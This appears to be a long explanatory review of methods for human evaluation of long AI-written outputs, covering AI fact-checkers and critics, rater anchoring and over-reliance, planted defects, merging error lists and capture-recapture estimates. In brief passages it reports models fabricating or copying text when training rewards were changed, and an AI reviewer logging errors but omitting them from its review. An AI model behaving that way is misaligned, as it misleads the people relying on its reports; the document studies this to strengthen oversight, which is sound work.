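In one study, human raters checked facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or lower, they used the human raters' majority verdict instead. On these 280 sentences, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

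| Who decided | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human majority for every sentence | 80.6% |
| AI for every sentence | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The advantage over the AI alone is small, and part of the last improvement may come from the raters' practice. Raters who saw the AI's evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3% without any evidence from the AI.

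Jain and colleagues also tested which information to show raters. The next table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

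Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Earlier the same year, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had raised the concern that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

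A critique is usually a verdict with an explanation, so it may carry the same risk. In the bus battery example, an evaluator could instead show the sentence from page 9 beside the source passage and let the rater decide whether they conflict. This works for claims with a source, but not for a missing chapter, which the critic has to describe in words.

The best help may also change over time. By the later round, the accuracy of individual raters working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

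### Whole papers and newer critics

All of these experiments used short texts, and Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time. For longer documents, there is some evidence about the critiques themselves. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) had Gemini comment on 246 published articles from leading information systems journals. Its comments were consistent but rarely insightful, and the researchers advise against using models for peer review without checking the results. The articles had already passed peer review, so obvious defects were probably rare, and a critic might do better on an unedited AI report.

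Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 commented on a paper's implications about seven times as often as human reviewers, but on its novelty less than a tenth as often. Human raters who know that a critic has such a bias can concentrate on the neglected subject. Otherwise, a long list of comments may suggest to them that the critic has covered everything.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines whether a critic should differ from the model that wrote the output. The experiment uses 30 pieces of code logged as written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reviews some of its own work, and models from other companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, review the same code. GPT-5.4 belongs to a later generation than Gemini 2.5, so a difference between them could reflect their abilities as well as their independence from Claude. Because all the reviewers are models,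 the experiment can show which critic finds more problems but not how a human rater would use the list.

### Searching only where the critique points

A rater who starts with a critique may concentrate on the passages it mentions and overlook the rest, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 72 reviews by 29 participants, nearly all professional developers. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic errors, in programs of 75 to 528 lines.

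Developers reviewed the same programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, they started with a review by GPT-4. In the third, they received a list of all the planted issues, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI to see what people would do with a perfect critic.

| | No AI review | Review by GPT-4 | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
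| Planted issues already in the review provided | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review provided | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported more issues but didn't find more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more serious than the additional ones from GPT-4. The reviews were longer and took just as much time.

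If developers had accepted all of GPT-4's correct findings and independently found half of the remaining planted issues, they would have found about 71%:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

Anchoring could explain why developers who had GPT-4's review found only 50% of the issues. They also commented on fewer different lines than developers without help, which suggests they searched less widely. But GPT-4 may simply have found the issues that developers would have found anyway. In that case, even a developer who read everything carefully would have gained little from its review.

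The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm from GPT-4's review. If the detection rate without help is one half, the standard error that Tufano and colleagues report for the review's effect is consistent with a true detection rate with help between about one third and two thirds.

Developers with the complete list spent at least as much time as the others, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better critic may help raters find more defects without making the review faster.

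### Pre-marked errors in translations

Evaluators of machine translation have tried a similar method with different results. In the *Error Span Annotation* (2024) protocol, raters mark each faulty passage as a minor or major error and then score the translation. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) adds a GPT-4-based system that marks possible errors in advance. The system deliberately marks too many, because raters can remove a false mark faster than they can find an unmarked error.

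The raters were 21 professional translators who judged translations from English into German. The text came in segments of 18 words on average.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |

Time per marked error fell by more than half, mostly because raters marked more errors in about the same time per segment. The AI alone marked 1.51 errors per segment. Some of the increase must come from errors that unaided raters overlooked or ignored, but some could come from false marks that raters failed to remove. The totals alone can't show how much each contributed.

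Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether raters still noticed errors that the AI hadn't marked. They corrupted some translations with obvious nonsense, such as "squirrels are never", and left it unmarked. Raters with AI marks caught the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them, so there was no sign that the marks had stopped raters from reading the unmarked text.

Length is a plausible reason for the difference from the code reviews. A rater who checks a mark in an 18-word segment will probably see the other words too, whereas a developer can check a comment on line 40 without ever reaching line 400. A 40-page report has even more text away from any given comment. The errors planted in the translations were also easier to notice, since nonsense about squirrels stands out more than a subtle fault in a program. The translation results are therefore weak evidence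 that anchoring won't be a problem for long outputs.

Raters became more cautious after seeing the AI critic fail to mark nonsense in a document. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before that one and 73% in the document just after. An evaluator could make raters more cautious by occasionally including a document in which the critic has missed something obvious.

Raters also agreed more with each other when they had AI marks, which Zouhar and colleagues take as a sign of better quality. But two people who start from the same marks will tend to agree even when the marks are wrong, so the higher agreement is only weak evidence of more accurate ratings.

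### Reading before seeing the critique

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after developers have submitted their own comments. They did not test this order, and their developers saw GPT-4's review from the start. Raters who received critiques or marks in the other experiments also saw them from the start. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they first have to decide for themselves.

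In the example with 20 defects, a selective rater who sees the critique first and adds nothing reports 10 real defects. A rater who writes down 8 before seeing the critique, then checks it just as selectively, reports 13. The three extra defects are all ones the critic missed, so the benefit of reading the output before the critique depends on how many of those the rater can find alone.

Reading the report before the critique also takes longer, adding four hours for a 40-page report at ten pages an hour. A rater who sees the critique first can check each item by reading only the passages it refers to, but should not claim to have reviewed the whole report.

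Reading independently before seeing the critique also has risks. After four hours, a tired rater may reject valid items in the critique that contradict their own impression. A rater who knows a critique is coming may read less carefully. The evaluator can reduce this second risk by saving the rater's first list before revealing the critique, because the list shows how much the rater found alone.

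An experiment on whether raters should read the report before or after the critique would need to use the same reports, critiques and total time for both groups. The most informative result would be the number of real defects raters found that weren't in the critique. If anchoring is serious, raters who read the report first should find more of these. The experimenter would also have to count how many valid critique items each group rejected, since reading the report first could make raters too confident in their own judgment.

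### Separate critics and other reading aids

An evaluator can ask one critic to check citations, another to check calculations and a third to look for omissions. This split is inefficient for people because each of them has to read the report, but the extra reading matters much less for models, which can reread it within minutes.

The human rater still has to check the critics' findings. If three critics list 20 findings each, checking all 60 at five minutes each takes five hours, which is longer than reading the report at ten pages an hour. The evaluator can keep the total near 20 by limiting each critic to its seven most serious findings. As with personas, critics with different instructions may produce much the same list when they all use the same model.

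Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI-written arguments about a sentence, one that it was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided the over-reliance caused by a single argument with a verdict, but it didn't improve accuracy, and raters may have ignored both arguments. Because both arguments addressed the same question, the result doesn't show how critics would perform if each looked for a different kind of defect.

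None of the experiments by Saunders, McAleese, Tufano, Zouhar, Jain and their colleagues combined critiques with different human perspectives, a limit on reading rate or a short checklist. Critiques might complement these methods. For example, a rater who has to write the city's decision from the bus report needs to use pages that the critique never mentions. They might also overlap, because a checklist item about citations adds little if the critic has already checked every citation.

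To test whether assigning raters a perspective changes how much critiques help them, an experimenter could compare four groups of raters: one with critiques, one with assigned perspectives, one with both and one with neither. The experiment would have to be large, because detecting a ten-point difference in the benefit of critiques between raters with and without assigned perspectives takes about four times as much data as detecting that critiques raise the detection rate by ten points on average.

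## Combining findings from raters with different roles

Raters with different tasks produce findings that differ in form as well as content. For the report on electric buses, the evaluator receives a table of ten traced claims, a spreadsheet and a list of gaps, and has to combine them into one list of defects and perhaps a score.

### Merging the lists

Suppose the three raters make these six entries.

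| Rater | Page | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracer | 9 | The source guarantees the batteries for eight years, not 12 |
| Source tracer | 22 | The cited study of winter driving doesn't exist |
| Recalculator | 14 | The savings should be €6.48 million, not €8.1 million |
| Recalculator | 14 | The table assumes that a bus lasts 15 years |
| Decision-maker | 9 and 14 | The pages disagree about how long a bus lasts |
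| Decision-maker | None | The report doesn't say when the depot gets its power connection |

Both entries about page 14 and the one about pages 9 and 14 describe the same defect, because the wrong lifetime caused the wrong total. The battery entry describes a separate defect, even though it also concerns a period of 12 years on page 9. A workable rule is to merge entries if one correction would remove them all, which leaves four defects here. Software that matched entries by page number would group these entries incorrectly.

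Researchers who evaluate machine translation have studied the matching problem closely. In their most detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each faulty passage and give it a category and a severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an average F1 of only 0.51 between the marks of two raters with the same instructions, even though a single shared character counted as a match. Most of the mismatch therefore came from raters marking different passages rather than drawing different boundaries around the same passage.

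Larger units of text make raters' findings easier to match. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that raters seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. An evaluator can therefore group entries by sentence or paragraph and have a person decide which ones describe the same defect. Each entry should quote the faulty passage, especially when a model writes the list. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for the position of each error, and at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the model had quoted.

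### Checking entries and settling disputes

Somebody has to check each entry in the merged list against the report and its sources. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied a similar step at Google. Professional translators received a list of errors in a news translation and could delete, change or add entries. They didn't know who had made the list. The table shows what they did with the lists for Chinese-to-English translations, as a share of the errors originally listed.

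| | Own earlier list | A colleague's list |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11% | 25% |
| Changed | 8% | 13% |
| Kept | 81% | 62% |
| New errors added | 30% | 59% |

When revising their lists, raters added far more errors than they deleted, so an adjudicator who may only accept or reject entries loses much of the benefit of revision. Agreement between separate groups of raters also rose after revision, from a character-level F1 of about 0.31 to about 0.37. Longer lists overlap more by chance, which may explain part of the increase.

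Riley and colleagues also planted false errors in some lists. Raters left 13% of them unchanged in the Chinese–English translations and 25% in the English–German ones, and one rater left 79% unchanged. An evaluator can likewise plant a few false entries to detect adjudicators who approve everything.

Inspection teams settle disputes at their meeting. Regnell and colleagues summarise three experiments, at Maryland, Bari and Strathclyde, in which meetings brought no net gain because teams found some new defects together but lost about as many that members had found alone. An adjudicator can avoid such losses by keeping every entry on record and giving a written reason for each rejection. Majority voting would make the losses worse. If only one of three raters traces sources, that rater's finding of a fabricated citation is outvoted two to one, although the other two never looked for the study.

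### When the adjudicator knows less than the specialist

One adjudicator rarely knows every field as well as the specialists do. A pharmacist may report a dangerous combination of drugs in a clinical summary, and the editor who compiles the findings may see nothing wrong with it. If a specialist's list has eight real defects and two false alarms, an adjudicator who can't tell them apart and rejects 30% of the list at random leaves 5.6 real defects and 1.4 false alarms on average. The list is no more reliable, since 80% of its entries are still real, but it has lost 30% of the real defects.

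Translation research suggests that less expert raters overlook many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) hired 13 professional translators to mark errors in English-to-Russian translations. Other raters had already marked the same translations for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. The professionals found 4.7 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 for the WMT raters. The professionals caught 90% of the errors the WMT raters had marked, while the WMT raters had caught only 21% of the errors the professionals marked.

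An adjudicator who confirmed only errors they would have noticed themselves might therefore discard most of a specialist's list. The actual loss should be smaller, because recognising an error that somebody points out is easier than finding it. Expertise explains only part of the gap. The professionals used a different method and took a median of 6.3 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds for the WMT raters. Some of the additional errors the professionals marked may also be matters of taste.

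Less expert raters can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) included a human translation that deliberately departed from the original's wording. Crowd workers ranked it below two machine systems, while professional translators ranked it above all the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. An adjudicator with the same preference would overrule specialists most often in the cases that most need their knowledge.

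None of these studies had a less expert adjudicator rule on a specialist's findings, so the size of the loss is unknown. Evaluators can limit the loss by dividing the decisions. The specialist supplies evidence that an outsider can check, such as the source passage next to the claim. The adjudicator merges entries and questions unclear ones, but passes a disputed entry to another specialist in the same role instead of rejecting it. The adjudicator or the client can decide how severe a defect is. Severity depends on how the defect would affect the client's decision, and a person who has seen all the lists can apply the same scale to each.

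### Agreement within a role and overlap between roles

The usual agreement statistics count a finding that only one rater reports as a disagreement. This makes sense when both raters had the same task, but raters with different tasks may both be right without sharing a single finding. Low overlap is then what the evaluator wanted. It can also mean that the raters were careless, and the statistics can't distinguish between these two causes.

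To find out, the evaluator can have two raters in the same role read one portion of the output and have raters from different roles read the same portion. Suppose two source tracers and a recalculator all read ten pages with 40 paragraphs, and each marks five paragraphs as faulty. The two tracers have four of these in common. They give the same verdict on 38 paragraphs, or 95%. Since each marks 12.5% of the paragraphs, they would agree on 78.1% by chance (0.125² + 0.875²), so

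κ = (0.95 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.77

| Pair | Marked by both | Marked by at least one | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two source tracers | 4 | 6 | 38 of 40 | 0.77 |
| Source tracer and recalculator | 0 | 10 | 30 of 40 | −0.14 |

The tracers agree well with each other, so the kappa of −0.14 between the tracer and the recalculator probably comes from their different tasks. Taken alone, that kappa would suggest that one of the raters had done bad work. If the tracers had only one marked paragraph in common, their own kappa would be 0.09, and the evaluator could conclude nothing about the roles. The evaluator needs a second recalculator for the same reason.

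Overlap between roles can also be too high. If the tracer and the recalculator kept finding the same defects, as readers with different perspectives largely did at Lund, the evaluator would be paying for separate roles that don't divide the work.

With only forty paragraphs, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.77 would run from about 0.46 to almost 1, so the evaluator should pool several reports before judging a role. Raters shouldn't know which pages a colleague will also read, because they may take more care on those pages. Ordinary kappa doesn't apply if raters mark passages of any length instead of judging fixed paragraphs. For such marks, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, that accounts for where each passage begins and ends.

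WMT already has raters score some of the same material. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that two raters marked each passage in most language pairs. All raters for a given language pair also completed the same control task, which took about an hour. Correlations between their control-task scores ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Neither a rater's speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement. Correlation doesn't measure constant differences in strictness, so two raters' scores could correlate at 1.0 even if one rater always gave 20 points less. The organisers can estimate such differences separately from the control task.

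### Severity weights

Evaluators can turn a list of errors into a score by giving each error points according to its severity. Freitag and colleagues set the weights that many translation researchers use with MQM.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Passage too garbled for raters to mark single errors | 25 |
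| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |

A lower score is better. If a report of 2,600 words has two major and three minor errors, it gets

2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13 points

or 5 points per 1,000 words. If one of the major errors is still in dispute, the evaluator can give a range of 3.1 to 5 points instead of hiding the disagreement.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. The weight therefore does not measure how much harm an error does. They also left out the "critical" level found in many versions of MQM, because its meaning often depends on the context and raters would have disagreed about it. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) keeps this level and gives it 10 points. With that weight, a tenfold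 overdose in a clinical summary would count as much as ten awkward phrases, which is still far too little.

Length also dilutes serious errors. One major error adds 1.9 points per 1,000 words to a 2,600-word report but only 0.4 to a 12,000-word one. Capping the number of errors causes a similar problem. Freitag and colleagues limited raters to the five worst errors per passage, which keeps the score between 0 and 25. This is sensible for a sentence or two but would hide most of the defects in a bad chapter. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), MQM scores from the most recent WMT evaluations have no upper limit.

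When raters have different roles, the evaluator should add up the points on the merged list. Freitag and colleagues averaged the scores of three raters, which was right for their study because all three had the same task. But if only the source tracer can find a fabricated citation, averaging scores of 5, 0 and 0 reduces its 5 points to 1.7, and adding another specialist reduces them further.

Averaging helped Freitag and colleagues even out differences in strictness. For Chinese–English, the strictest of their six raters gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. If each role has only one rater, strictness can't be averaged out, so a strict source tracer will make the sources look worse than the figures. Comparisons between models are still fair if the same tracer checks every model's reports.

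Newer methods depend less on a fixed formula. At WMT in 2025, the organisers used MQM for only two language pairs. For the others, they used Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark the errors and then choose a score themselves. Marking the errors first should make the score more considered, but nobody can recalculate it from the marked errors. Kocmi announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (March 2026) that the organisers were preparing a new "contrastive" protocol, which presumably has raters compare translations directly.

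Popov and colleagues had translators use five levels of severity and rate accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation was the most fluent, scoring 87 out of 100 against 84 for the best machine translation, but two machine translations were more accurate. Combining accuracy and fluency into a single score would have hidden this difference.

### A fabricated citation under four rules

Suppose each rater scores one aspect of a report out of ten. In report A, the source tracer finds a fabricated citation, while the recalculator and the decision-maker find nothing wrong. Report B has moderate flaws in every aspect, and report C has good sources but incorrect figures.

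| Report | Sources | Figures | Use for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the aspects.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three aspects | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | A, B, C |
| Minimum: only the lowest aspect counts | 2 | 7 | 3 | B, C, A |
| Veto: a fabricated citation fails the report, otherwise average | Fails | 7.0 | 6.7 | B, C |
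| Lexical order: sources decide, other aspects only break ties | 2 | 7 | 8 | C, B, A |

The average ranks the report with the invented study first because the two tens outweigh the tracer's finding, even though the raters who gave them never looked at the sources. Averaging is reasonable when a strength in one aspect makes up for a weakness in another, such as when clear figures make up for clumsy prose.

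Taking the minimum score prevents a high score from offsetting a low one, but it makes the result depend on the harshest rater. If each of three raters independently gives a good report a wrongly low score 10% of the time, about 27% of good reports will get a low minimum (1 − 0.9³), and adding roles raises that percentage. The minimum also ignores every score except the lowest, so a report with scores of 2, 9 and 9 gets the same result as one with 2, 3 and 3.

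A veto applies only to defects that the evaluator has named in advance, so it is easier to defend than the minimum. As with required criteria in a rubric, the list should be short, and a second source tracer should confirm the finding before the report fails. When Bologna and colleagues combined physicians' ratings of single sentences, they used a strict veto, under which one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. This can work for answers of a few sentences, but hardly any 40-page report would pass. For relevance and the communication of risks, they used the opposite rule, under which one good sentence was enough. This rule suits risks because an answer doesn't need to mention them in every sentence.

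With lexical order, higher quality elsewhere can't make up for worse sources. But a trivial difference in the first aspect also overrides a large one in the next. Report C beats report B because its sources score one point higher, even though its figures score four points lower. Fixed bands reduce this problem. If any score from 7 to 10 counts as "good", B and C tie on sources and B wins on figures.

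For most long outputs, the best compromise is probably to combine a short list of vetoes with an average of the scores for the remaining aspects. The evaluator should still publish the separate scores and the merged list. A client may only need to delete the fabricated citation from report A to have the best of the three reports, whereas someone choosing a model needs to know that the model invents sources.

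### Separate rewards for errors and passages

Developers can also use error lists to train a model. In ordinary training from human preferences, the model receives one reward for the whole text, so the reward doesn't show which sentence was faulty. In 2023, Wu and colleagues instead had raters mark errors in short answers to factual questions, and trained a separate reward model for each of three types of error.

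| Type of error | Unit judged | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The reward models for relevance and facts give +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one. A short sentence that is relevant but false scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a relevant and true one scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The reward for completeness comes at the end of the answer.

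Models trained this way made fewer errors of each type than models trained on overall preferences. In 200 comparisons, raters also preferred these models' answers overall 30.5% of the time and the other models' 24.5% of the time, but that difference could be chance. Marking errors took raters about six minutes per question, the same as choosing between answers. The answers were only about 100 words long, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for reports.

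The three rewards also traded off against one another. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight for relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factual fell from 86% to 76%. The model copied long passages from its sources when the relevance reward was removed, and made things up when the factuality reward was removed. Developers therefore have to check the other aspects when they set the weight of one.

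Raters in this experiment also didn't check the facts in passages they had already marked as irrelevant. This saves time, but a false statement in such a passage is then recorded only as irrelevant. When raters have separate roles, the source tracer should check these passages anyway.

Recent training with rubrics involves the same choice of how to combine findings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, groups its criteria so that, in effect, failing one criterion vetoes the credit for its group, and the group scores are then added together.

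A veto on the whole output is harder to use in training than in a final evaluation. If all eight reports a model writes contain a fabricated citation, they all score zero, and the training procedure has no information about which was closest to acceptable. With a large penalty for each fabricated citation instead, a report with one would still score higher than a report with six.

Training needs far more error lists than specialists can write, so models have to produce most of them. Almaghout and colleagues found that models' marks overlapped less with people's (F1 of 0.39 to 0.44) than people's did with each other (0.51). The gap was much wider for minor errors (0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33 between people). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that its best automated evaluator finds translation errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Evaluator design may explain the difference,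 since Almaghout and colleagues used simple prompts and switched off reasoning in two of their four models. Neither study tested error lists for research reports, where an evaluator has to open sources and compare distant pages.

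## Measuring what the raters miss

A merged list of findings contains only the defects that somebody noticed, and agreement between raters is little help in estimating how many they missed. If two raters find the same ten defects, they agree perfectly, whether the report has ten defects or forty.

Raters' confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, though they may have been thinking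 of the 14 sound ones. The drafts were also far shorter than a research report.

Software inspectors have judged their own work better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) mentions a study in which inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found, with a median error of zero. They guessed too high about as often as too low, but any single estimate could still be far off.

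An evaluator can measure what raters miss by planting defects in the output and counting how many the raters find. The alternative is to estimate how many defects the raters missed from the overlap between their lists.

### Counting planted defects

The experimenter alters a report in a few places and records the changes. After the raters have read it, a grader who doesn't know which instructions they were given compares the defects they listed with the record. In the NASA experiment, two people graded every list this way. Basili and colleagues discussed and re-marked the results several times before settling on a final set of defects, then re-marked the pilot results against that set.

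Suppose a report has ten planted defects. A team of three spends 15 hours on it and reports 15 items, of which six are planted defects, four are real defects that were already there, and five are false alarms. The detection rate for planted defects is 60%. The experimenter should publish the number of false alarms and the hours spent alongside that rate, because a team could raise it by marking every paragraph as faulty or by spending much longer on the report.

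Planted defects can also help to estimate how many real ones the report contains. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972:

real defects = real defects found × planted defects / planted defects found

In the example, this gives 4 × 10 / 6, or about seven real defects, of which about three are still unfound. The formula assumes that raters find real defects as easily as planted ones. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others objected that planted software defects are much easier to find. If the team finds 60% of the planted defects but only 20% of the real ones, the four real defects it found imply a total of 20 rather than seven.

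### Recent results from scientific papers

Several recent studies planted errors in whole scientific papers but tested AI reviewers instead of people. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial tools. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 planted mistakes. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) planted 450 errors in 150 papers on supply chains and medicine.

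| Study | Planted errors that AI reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Litvak | 30% to 71% per system, 93% for all systems together |
| *ProReviewer* | 27% for the best system |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% |
| Parekh and colleagues | 50% in single papers, 60% in small batches, 2.8% in large batches |

Part of the gap between 71% and 27% comes from the reviewers, since the best system in *ProReviewer* ran on a small model. Another part comes from the scoring rule, which counted an error as found only if the system listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The system sometimes noted an error in its log but left it out of the review. A human rater can also notice a defect and not write it down.

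The detection rate also depends considerably on which errors the experimenter plants. Parekh and colleagues found that models caught 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of typographical errors and 50% of sentences with reversed meanings. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Planted defects are therefore much better for comparing two groups of raters on the same reports than for measuring how many errors raters catch in everyday work.

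The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which he had created by deleting information from a paper. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that clinicians may also find omissions especially hard to spot. A trial that tested raters only on wrong figures and altered claims would overstate how well they catch errors.

### Making the planted defects realistic

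The safest source of realistic defects is the author's own mistakes. The experimenters restored defects that people had made while writing NASA's documents or had discovered later in development. An evaluator can do the same with AI outputs by restoring defects that specialists or clients found in a model's earlier reports.

If there are too few of these, the experimenter has to invent some. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of small changes. One raises a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 times to 2.5 times but leaves 2.25 in the results. Another changes the claim that a method performs about as well as earlier ones to a claim that it beats them all.

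Errors planted in a report to test raters can be too easy to detect because they contradict the text around them. A model that wrongly assumes a bus lasts 15 years will often use the same number in its table, conclusion and summary, so a reader who compares those passages finds no conflict. To imitate this mistake, the experimenter has to use the wrong number throughout the report.

Planting an error can also leave traces, such as a sentence in a different style. To check for these, the experimenter can show passages to people who have no access to the sources and ask them to pick out the altered ones. If they do better than chance, raters in the trial might notice the traces rather than the error itself.

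A pretest can show whether planted defects are too easy or too hard to find. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports one in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors and were asked only to identify any problems. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a security flaw, and nobody fully identified a contradiction about how the system processed data. Three people are too few to estimate detection rates, but the result shows that difficulty depends on the reader's expertise. The experimenter shouldn't discard every defect that nobody finds in a pretest, since raters may also miss those defects in practice.

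### Defects that were already there

An AI-written report will usually contain defects before anyone plants more, since even published papers contain mistakes. In 60 AI papers, the checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. The checker caught 60% of planted mistakes. If it caught the same share of real ones, the papers contained about 440, or about seven per paper.

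If a rater reports a real defect that nobody planted, a grader who checks only the record of planted defects will count it as a false alarm. Someone therefore has to check every reported item that isn't in that record, and the rule for accepting items can greatly change the result. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked 200 reports in which models had detected an error. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. The models raised 101 false alarms if both radiologists had to confirm an error, but only 37 if one was enough.

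The experimenter should choose the rule before the trial and apply it to every group. It also helps if specialists correct the reports before the experimenter plants defects, although they will miss some of the existing ones.

### Estimating the total from overlap

An evaluator with a single report for a client usually can't plant errors in it, but capture-recapture works with the unaltered text. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the animals caught on one day and check how many of those caught on another day have marks. In an evaluation, the first rater's list of errors serves as the first catch and the second rater's list as the second. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction into software inspection to 1992.

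Suppose one rater finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second rater found six of the first rater's 20, or 30%. If that rater also found 30% of all the defects, the 15 on the second list are 30% of the total:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two raters together found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 defects, so 21 remain.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives 47:

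(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 47

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the total number of defects runs from the 29 already found to about 67. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson prefer intervals to single numbers because intervals give more information (*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, 2002).

The evaluator also needs to check both lists carefully before calculating the estimate. If five of the first rater's items are false alarms that the second rater didn't report, the estimate should be 15 × 15 / 6, or about 38, instead of 50. If the evaluator fails to notice that two differently worded items describe the same defect, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 60.

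### Easy defects and small teams

The simple formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a report has 25 easy defects, which each rater finds with a 70% chance, and 25 hard ones, which each finds with a 10% chance. Each rater finds 20 on average. The lists share 12.5, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives

20 × 20 / 12.5 = 32

instead of 50. Raters who miss the same things make a report look almost finished.

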